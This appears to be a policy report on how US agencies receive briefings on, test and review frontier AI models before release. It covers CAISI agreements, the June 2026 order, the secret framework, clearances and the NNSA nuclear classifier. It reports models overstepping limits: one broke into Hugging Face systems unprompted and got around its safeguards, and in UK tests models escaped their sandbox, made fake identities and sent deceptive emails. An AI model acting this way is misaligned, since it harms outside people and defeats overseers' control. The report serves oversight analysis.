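Anthropic's account is probably true. The company would have been foolish to make a false claim about two agencies that could easily contradict it, particularly while it was in court with the Pentagon. But nobody outside those meetings knows what its staff showed officials, or whether CISA heard as much as the White House did.

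### From the White House to the banks

About a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent held their conference call with technology chiefs. CNBC first reported the call, citing two anonymous sources. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) lists as participants Amodei, Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and the heads of the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. According to heise online, they discussed how to secure AI models and how to respond if the models came to favor attackers.

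Ramkumar and colleagues seem to describe the same call and also name National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Vance feared that models such as Mythos would be used to attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments couldn't cope. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives.

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and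 similar models and were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about the same subject that Friday.

The evidence for this meeting is stronger than for the call, because Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed it on television. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* places the meeting at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. But Hassett said that Bessent brought the bankers to the Treasury, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentions anyone from Anthropic, so American Banker is probably mistaken.

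When Bessent warned the banks about Mythos, his own department could not test it. Ten days later the Treasury was still seeking access, according to the Miami Herald, while JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were trying the model on their own systems. Bessent and Powell had to trust what others told them about it, and the main point turned out to be right. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps and a continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. These findings are more measured than Anthropic's "far ahead", but they would still justify a warning to banks.

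It is less clear whether the briefings gave the government any say over the model's release. Hassett spoke of "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials "have figured everything out". In its system card for the model, Anthropic presents the restriction as its own decision, made because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The accounts could differ because Anthropic made the decision itself and then told officials, who took this for an agreement. Neither side has published anything that would settle the question.

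By early May officials were asking more openly for a say. They asked Anthropic not to extend Mythos to more companies for the time being, and the White House was considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models. Trump refused to sign the text on that subject on 21 May. Ramkumar and colleagues reported that Cairncross took charge of the response, which annoyed other officials who wanted more influence over it.

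### Classified briefings for House staff

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed Congress later, on Thursday 23 April, in separate classified sessions for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had announced Mythos 16 days earlier, and OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users the week before. Even so, Axios called this one of the first briefings lawmakers had received from the big AI companies on the cyber threat from the new models.

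A committee aide described the sessions and their subjects, and both companies confirmed that they had been briefing Congress. OpenAI said it had met with several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. An Anthropic spokesperson described the briefing as part of the company's regular contact with congressional staff. The evidence that these briefings took place is therefore stronger than the evidence for the early Mythos briefings, although the contents of these briefings are secret.

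The aide said the companies discussed their new models and what these could mean for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation has little to do with what Mythos or GPT-5.4-Cyber can do to a power grid, but American labs want the government's help against it.

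When the staff meet the companies separately, each lab can speak more freely because its rival isn't listening. But if each lab chooses its own tests, the staff can't tell which model is more dangerous.

### What a briefing adds to a system card

A lab publishes a model's test results and known risks in a system card, often on the day of release. The card for Mythos Preview covers how Anthropic trained the model, what outside testing it arranged and how it decided on the release. Anyone can read it, including critics who may spot a badly designed test, and the company can't later deny what it wrote. Officials who have only heard a briefing have no such text to check.

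But a briefing can include information that a lab can't responsibly publish. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Publishing a list of the unrepaired flaws would help criminals, but CISA could use a private copy to alert the software's owners. Whether Anthropic gave officials any such list is unknown. It says it described the model's "full capabilities", which could mean a technical annex or a few slides. Officials can also ask about plans, such as which companies will get the model next, and the answer may matter to them as much as any test score.

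Briefings also give officials time to prepare, though the amount varies widely. Deep research went on sale three days after OpenAI showed it to officials, who could have done little in between except tell their colleagues. For Mythos, the government had at least nine days before the announcement. That was enough time to call technology chiefs and arrange a meeting with the banks, but far too little to repair old software in hospitals or water plants. Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public gave defenders much more time than the briefings did.

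OpenAI's visit in July 2026 may have given officials more notice. Altman was due to preview a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. The Next Web (2026) reported that the preview would include the model's record of getting around its own safeguards, and that Altman was pressing for quick approval. In early September, Axios (2026) still expected the release of OpenAI's Astra "any day now". If Astra was the model that Altman previewed, officials had about five weeks' notice, which is long enough for a government laboratory to run its own tests if the company hands over the model.

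## Voluntary government testing and the unpublished review procedure

Government staff who test a model themselves can choose the tasks and see the results directly, rather than relying on the tasks a lab chose and the scores it presents. They can repeat a test until they trust the result, try attacks the lab never thought of, and run the same test on a rival's model. But the lab still decides whether they get access, to which version, and for how long, and those terms largely determine what the testers can find out.

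### Agreements with CAISI and the UK institute

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic had already given the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024, and the institute completed its tests and shared the results, MeriTalk reported. The two governments' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together.

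NIST gives a little more detail about the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. Some of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations covered unreleased models. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called those partnerships "ongoing".

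Meta was not on the list. According to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), the White House publicly urged Meta in late June to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing.

CAISI has since lost some of its distance from the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the center had no permanent leader and had stopped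 publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A tester who answers to the president's staff may still measure a model correctly, but outsiders can't check unpublished results, and the same White House offices also negotiate with labs over release dates.

### What the testers get

A publicly available model usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mainly shows how hard its refusals are to get around. To find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, testers need a copy without them. NIST says developers "frequently" supply such copies, so some labs may not.

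The British institute works this way too, and its July 2026 tests show how much officials can learn from testing. It gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important filters that block hacking. The models then left the intended test environment and targeted real people and organizations, creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute published the finding and began building tighter network controls. No lab would have planned such a demonstration for officials. The episode also shows that careless government testing can cause trouble.

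Government testers can use a model through an interface, sending requests to a copy on the lab's computers, where the lab may be able to see the requests and can cut off access. If they have the model's weights, they can run it on government machines and retrain it, for example to see whether a thief could remove its safeguards. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which kind of access labs give. The provision for classified testing suggests that some copies run on secured machines, since officials can't type secret attack methods into an ordinary commercial service. Even then, a lab might install a locked copy and keep control of the weights.

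The announcement also doesn't specify how long access lasts or what a lab may refuse once it has signed. A lab can decline to sign, and CAISI can't stop a release, but that leaves much to negotiate, such as whether a lab must supply a version of its model without safeguards or explain how it trained the model. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the newer review under the June order to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and internal safety tests. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about every leading model would be a tempting target for spies.

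### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests for hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. As the White House text lays it out, a model would pass through these stages:

1. Agencies measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with the classified benchmark.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether it counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
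3. The lab may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The lab and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the date the lab plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports commonly describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't specify how long must pass between release to those partners and release to the public. If a lab gives the government a model on 1 March and its partners get it on 31 March, a public release on 1 April or in June would be consistent with the order.

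The text is also vague about the NSA director's role. It directs several departments to determine the threshold for a covered model, then says the NSA director shall make "such a determination". This could mean setting the threshold, deciding on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake if one official sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the work, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on the labs for money. The extra time would be hard to fit into a 30-day review, but outside assessors could check the benchmark before any model arrives. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision goes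 to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into networks would not qualify. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general.

Section 3(c), the clause that matters most to the labs, provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't cite this section as their authority to require a license, but the clause doesn't ban licensing, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. This allowed the Commerce Department to use export rules against Fable 5 ten days later. Section 5 also rules out lawsuits based on the order itself, so a lab that thought officials had mishandled its model would have to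 sue under some other law.

Accounts differ on how much stricter the abandoned May draft was. The Next Web described its 90-day review as compulsory. But the day before the planned signing, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that the draft would set up a voluntary framework, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, wrote that the draft "called on" developers to provide access up to 90 days ahead. A voluntary review seems more likely, because the Reuters account draws on people familiar with a briefing that officials had just given OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller lab, Reflection AI. If the review was voluntary, the labs mainly gained time in those two weeks.

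### The framework the White House kept private

A White House official announced on Monday 3 August that the framework was complete, but gave no details of what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). On 4 August, officials went through the finished document with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

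The officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially working from memory afterwards, Axios reported.

People who were briefed on the meetings described the framework's main points to Axios. A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies review each model and keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

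"Employees" would have limited access to the model during those 30 days. This probably refers to government employees, because the order calls for protection against "insider risk" when the government holds a model, and the rule appears next to the ones about storage and logs. Nolan takes it to mean the lab's own staff, which would be a serious restriction, since labs use unreleased models in their own work. Companies that can't reread the document may well disagree about this too.

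Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model most accurately shows what customers will get, but a dangerous ability can emerge months earlier, while the lab is already using the model internally. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. A review in the last month before release could easily miss early activity like this. The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause, according to Axios, whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

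The administration has barely explained the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official, when asked about that, told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

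Smaller labs complained that they couldn't sensibly decide whether to join a framework they hadn't seen, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that such firms would stay out for that reason. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model at all, and some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". An exemption would spare these companies a delay but could reduce their sales.

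Other critics raised different objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Jake Taylor, who set up the government's testing center and now runs an AI company, argued for public, standardized tests (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

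A Semafor columnist was calmer. He wrote that the government was not hiding a procedure, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argued that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that private companies understand AI safety better than the government does. He thought the review would mostly give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack as well as defense, and that this was worth keeping private.

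He is probably right about the state of the science, as the undefined terms suggest, but that is a weak reason not to publish the framework. Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because labs could train a model to do badly on them and foreign spies could learn what the NSA considers hard. But exam boards keep their papers secret and still publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. A few pages on whom a lab should contact, how long a review lasts and how officials protect the model would reveal very little to an enemy.

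### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came up for review in June, before the framework existed and while Fable 5 was still off the market. The offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit its initial release to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that such models were now usually handled this way.

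Altman complied with the request. He wrote in a memo to employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks later". The model became publicly available on 9 July.

A cabinet secretary was asking whether agencies had approved a model, though the order Trump had signed that same month contains no approval step. The order would also have let OpenAI help choose the trusted partners, while in June the government at least had to approve them. We don't know what the testers found or whether any agency had doubts. GPT-5.6 may be the first case where an American company agreed to restrict a launch after the government asked in advance. Axios called it the first time the government had made such a request, but that is doubtful because Axios also reported that officials had tried to stop Anthropic from releasing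 a model.

Astra should have been an easier case, because the framework was finished by then. OpenAI rated it the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. It is also a closed model, so it seems to fit the framework's definition as well as any model could. OpenAI had released it by 9 September, 36 days after the White House meeting, which left enough time for a full 30-day review.

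It is unclear whether officials used that time. Axios' report of that date doesn't describe the government's tests of Astra or their results. Its sources said that companies still lacked answers to basic questions, including how to approach the government and who reviews the models. OpenAI is very unlikely to have had this problem, since it had worked closely with officials on GPT-5.6 two months earlier. A lab going through its first review would have had a harder time.

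### Models the administration reportedly turned back

In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

If this is right, it is the most important fact known about the review, but the evidence is thin. VandeHei doesn't name the models, give dates or attribute the claim to a source, even an anonymous one. He attributes the scrutiny and the slowing to the NSA, but the rest, including the rejection, to "the administration", which could mean Lutnick or the White House.

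Some of the "several" may be cases already in the news. The administration pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and GPT-5.6 might also count, since the government delayed its wider release. "Rejected" is harder to match to a known case. It suggests that a lab presented a finished model, officials said no, and the lab withheld it without telling anyone. This is plausible because neither side would gain much by announcing it. The arrangement would not break section 3(c) as long as the lab formally agreed to wait.

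VandeHei calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking", though he can't explain why officials keep it secret. The NSA may well have been right each time. But if it turned down a safe model because of a badly designed test, the lab might never learn which test that was, and no outside expert could point out the mistake.

### How voluntary the review is

The order sets no penalty for a lab that does not take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a lab may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Many suppliers face this kind of pressure and can tolerate it. An export-control letter that takes a product off the market the same evening is more severe.

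Suppose a lab has a closed model about as good at hacking as Mythos. If it submits the model for testing, it loses perhaps a month of sales, plus however long the partners' stage lasts. If it doesn't, it can launch at once, but officials may hear of a jailbreak from a competitor and act before they have run any tests. By then the lab would have customers who depend on the model. Most executives would accept the month's delay, even if they thought a court would eventually strike down an export order.

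But Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still had to withdraw the model. The June order does not protect models that have been through review. A lab that takes part can hear objections early and get to know the officials who might raise them, which could be worth a month's delay, but it can't count on the government not to intervene afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that labs also cooperate for other reasons. OpenAI began working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the export controls, according to Axios' source. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Meta had still not joined in late June, when the White House responded with a public appeal, so a lab can refuse, at least for a while. Companies whose models don't worry the NSA have the freest choice, but those are also the models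 officials least need to test.

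## Cleared employees and partnerships with national laboratories

Some questions officials want to ask a lab are secret. If a weapons scientist asks whether a model can solve a certain step in bomb design, she reveals that the step matters. She can therefore ask only someone with a security clearance, or test the model herself on a computer that the lab's staff can't monitor. Lab employees don't usually need a clearance to tell officials what they know about their own model, since those facts belong to the company. Clearances mainly affect what officials can ask and what they can tell the lab in return.

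### How a lab employee gets a clearance

People can't apply for a US security clearance on their own initiative, and a lab can't request one just because an employee would find it useful. The usual process has five steps:

1. A government agency sponsors the company, normally because it wants the company to do classified work under a contract.
2. The government vets the company itself, including any foreign owners. Certain managers, among them a senior one, must get clearances too.
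3. The company nominates the employees it needs for the contract. Each fills in a long questionnaire about past jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant, which can take many months.
4. An official decides whether the person is eligible. The employee then signs a secrecy agreement that normally lasts for life.
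5. For each secret, the employee also needs a "need to know", meaning that the work requires it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who installs models for the Air Force has no right to read the NSA's files on foreign hackers.

Access to some intelligence also requires separate approvals, occasionally with a polygraph test. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear-weapons secrets, so a Pentagon clearance alone doesn't give an engineer access to a weapons laboratory's files.

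A job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* at OpenAI suggests that the company now has a lot of clearance work. The specialist would manage a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, nominations, visits, briefings and debriefings, keep records in the government's clearance databases, and help reduce the backlog. The ideal candidate already has Top Secret eligibility and access to compartmented intelligence, and has handled clearances for a defense contractor, an intelligence agency or a similar employer. The advertisement doesn't give the number of cleared employees or the teams they work in, but given the workload, there are probably more than a handful.

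The stated purpose of the job is to support "classified programs" and government customers. Clearances are therefore concentrated where there are government contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and that The Intercept sued to obtain the records. At these companies, the people most likely to have clearances are those who install and adapt models for agencies. A researcher who sees a model learn to break into networks during training may well have none, because no contract requires it. A lab that does no classified work may have no one with whom officials can discuss classified information, even if its models are just as dangerous.

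### What a cleared employee can't pass on

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model correctly explains a secret step in making a weapon. They tell a cleared engineer at the lab nine days before launch. The manager who decides on the launch has no clearance. The engineer can advise a delay, but she can't explain why or describe the problem in the lab's ordinary bug tracker. The manager has to trust or overrule her without being able to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of a delay.

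The lab can reduce this problem by getting clearances for more of its decision-makers, if an agency will sponsor them. Or the agency can write an unclassified version of its warning. That takes time and somebody willing to do it, but it lets people without clearances act on the warning.

Anthropic's Mythos model became a real example of secret test results in June 2026. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, said that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gives a milder account from an unnamed official, that the model found vulnerabilities in such systems. Finding a vulnerability is much easier than breaking in, and outsiders can't tell which account is right because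 the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The details of the flaws are presumably secret. If so, most of the people who built Mythos can't learn exactly what it did, though they would be best placed to judge whether the next model will do it better.

### Researchers from abroad

Generally, only US citizens can get a security clearance, though in rare cases the government grants a foreigner limited access for a particular task. Labs, however, recruit worldwide. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who can't get a clearance must be lower, since the estimate includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The article also cites a count of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In the latest count, which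 included NeurIPS 2024, 38 percent had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Labs don't publish figures for their own staff, but the person who best understands a surprising result may often be unable to attend the classified meeting about it.

Export law can keep foreign employees away from a model even when no classified information is involved. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the models for eighteen days. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

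Safety testing is especially likely to trigger these rules. If a tester succeeds in getting weapons information out of a model, the answer may count as controlled technical data that the lab has "exported" to that tester. The government's policy under the arms-export rules is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so labs may have to exclude Chinese researchers from some tests for biological or nuclear danger.

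The Just Security article recommends technology control plans, which defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to decide who may see what. Under such a plan, most employees would get only basic checks. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who can move a model's weights would face the strictest scrutiny. This seems much better than a ban by nationality because it would help labs keep good testers, although vetted foreigners still couldn't receive the NSA's classified information.

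### What memorandum 11 offers willing companies

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addresses some of these difficulties. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that would help to secure the most advanced AI technology. The memorandum lists things these partnerships "may include":

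- Agencies can share threat intelligence, for instance that a foreign spy service is trying to steal a particular lab's weights.
- Agencies and labs can hold joint red-team exercises.
- Agencies can help labs to vet their staff.
- They can also work with labs on security research that no company could do alone, help protect data centers, and give technical support like that which defense contractors receive.

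Most of this help goes from the government to the labs. The section is about protecting models from theft and distillation, and it includes no request for companies to report what their models can do. The red-team exercises might be an exception, because government staff who attacked a model's safeguards would see for themselves what the model does once the safeguards fail. If they attacked a lab's network instead, they would learn about its security. The term "AI red-team" could describe either kind of exercise, and the memorandum doesn't specify which.

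Labs could benefit a lot from government help with vetting because they can't easily do it themselves. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires a firm to investigate an employee must disclose the nature of the inquiry, and the employee can ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation. But the lab might then take a good researcher off a project because of a recommendation that it can't examine and the researcher can't rebut.

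Officials in a partnership of this kind may also learn things that the memorandum doesn't mention. People who plan the defense of a data center for a year will probably learn roughly what the lab is training there and when it expects to finish. But they are security specialists and may not know whom to tell at CAISI. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so four agencies could approach the same lab separately. It also doesn't require them to disclose the partnerships they set up, or even how many companies were willing.

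### Why nuclear risk needs the national laboratories

Testers can usually check whether a model has written a working cyberattack by running the attack against a practice computer, but they have to check a nuclear weapon design against what weapons designers know, and much of that knowledge is secret under the Atomic Energy Act. The government interprets the law to mean that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without access to government documents.

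A lab therefore can't judge on its own whether its model's answers are dangerous. Its staff may be alarmed by fluent nonsense or overlook a correct detail that would save a foreign weapons program two years. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card for o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024. The company had used no classified information in its tests, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It believed o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

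The relevant part of the Department of Energy is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

### Anthropic's classifier for nuclear questions

In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in one before, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot program ran until February 2025 and extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers could already use Claude 3 Sonnet when the tests began, and Anthropic had launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, months before Axios reported that the NNSA would test it. So the NNSA learned what released products could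 do, possibly including things Anthropic didn't know. Firstpost noted that Anthropic disclosed no findings when it announced the tests.

After a year of testing, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation is about making nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic's team.
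2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test conversations, some harmful and some harmless, starting from examples that the NNSA supplied.
4. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the verdicts were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial conversations solved a problem for both sides, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations.

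In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its verdicts were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful conversations it missed, which made up 3.8 percent of all the test conversations, so about 73 percent of the test conversations were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. If there were 300, about 220 would have been harmful and the other 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Zero false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to almost 4 percent.

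The test can't rule out that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Because real users rarely ask about building bombs, even that rate could make most flags false alarms. If a day's traffic included 10,000 harmless conversations and five harmful ones, reviewers would get about 100 false alarms along with the five real cases. The score may also somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Anthropic adjusted the classifier between rounds and built the test from the same agency's examples.

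By the time Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* on 21 August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic as an experiment. The classifier produced false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was switched on. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well, but its account gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations were missed.

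As far as the public accounts show, officials learned nothing about unreleased models from the classifier itself. Information mostly went from the government to the company. The project still solved the problem of the engineer and the uncleared manager, because the NNSA wrote down what it knew in a form that people without clearances could use.

Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, so that other labs could build similar filters with the NNSA. The forum has a group on nuclear risks that works on shared tests and safeguards. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because a badly chosen detail could help someone build a weapon. This caution is reasonable, but the public may never learn which labs have such a filter.

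### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models to the three weapons laboratories for use on the government's own problems. OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three laboratories share. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) notes that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration.

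Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The machine had moved to a classified network earlier that year, and its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. But Venado did not give officials an early view of new models. OpenAI had been selling access to o3 since April, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is dated 7 August, so anyone with a ChatGPT account could use a newer model than the weapons scientists had on Venado. The delay was probably due to the time it takes to install software on a classified machine.

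Scientists at Los Alamos could learn something about OpenAI's model that the company had no way of finding out. A weapons scientist can give the model secret data and see whether it solves a problem that only a few hundred people understand. If it does, that is an important finding about a product already in public use. Los Alamos's staff work for a contractor, Triad National Security, which runs the laboratory for the NNSA, so the scientist's finding has to reach the agency before any official knows about it. To reach OpenAI, it has to go to one of the company's cleared employees.

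OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and consultations on AI safety with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. If officials heard anything about unreleased models through this partnership, they most likely heard it in those consultations. The announcement has only one sentence about them, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers discuss future models or just help with the current one.

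Before the Venado deal, OpenAI and Los Alamos had worked with wet laboratories, where people handle real biological material, to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon. They also developed tests of how AI systems that handle both images and text affect what scientists can do in the lab. Such tests reveal much more than written questions do, because many people who can describe an experiment can't carry it out. In describing this work, OpenAI refers to "the most advanced models" but doesn't say whether any of them was unreleased at the time.

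### The scientist sessions and the Genesis Mission

In 2025 more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories took part in the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session. They gave frontier models problems from their own fields, judged the answers and wrote structured feedback, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). The test was demanding because specialists such as fusion physicists notice errors that a general audience would miss. The companies received the feedback to help them improve future systems. Officials could presumably have read it too, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any report to the government on dangers or any testing of unreleased models.

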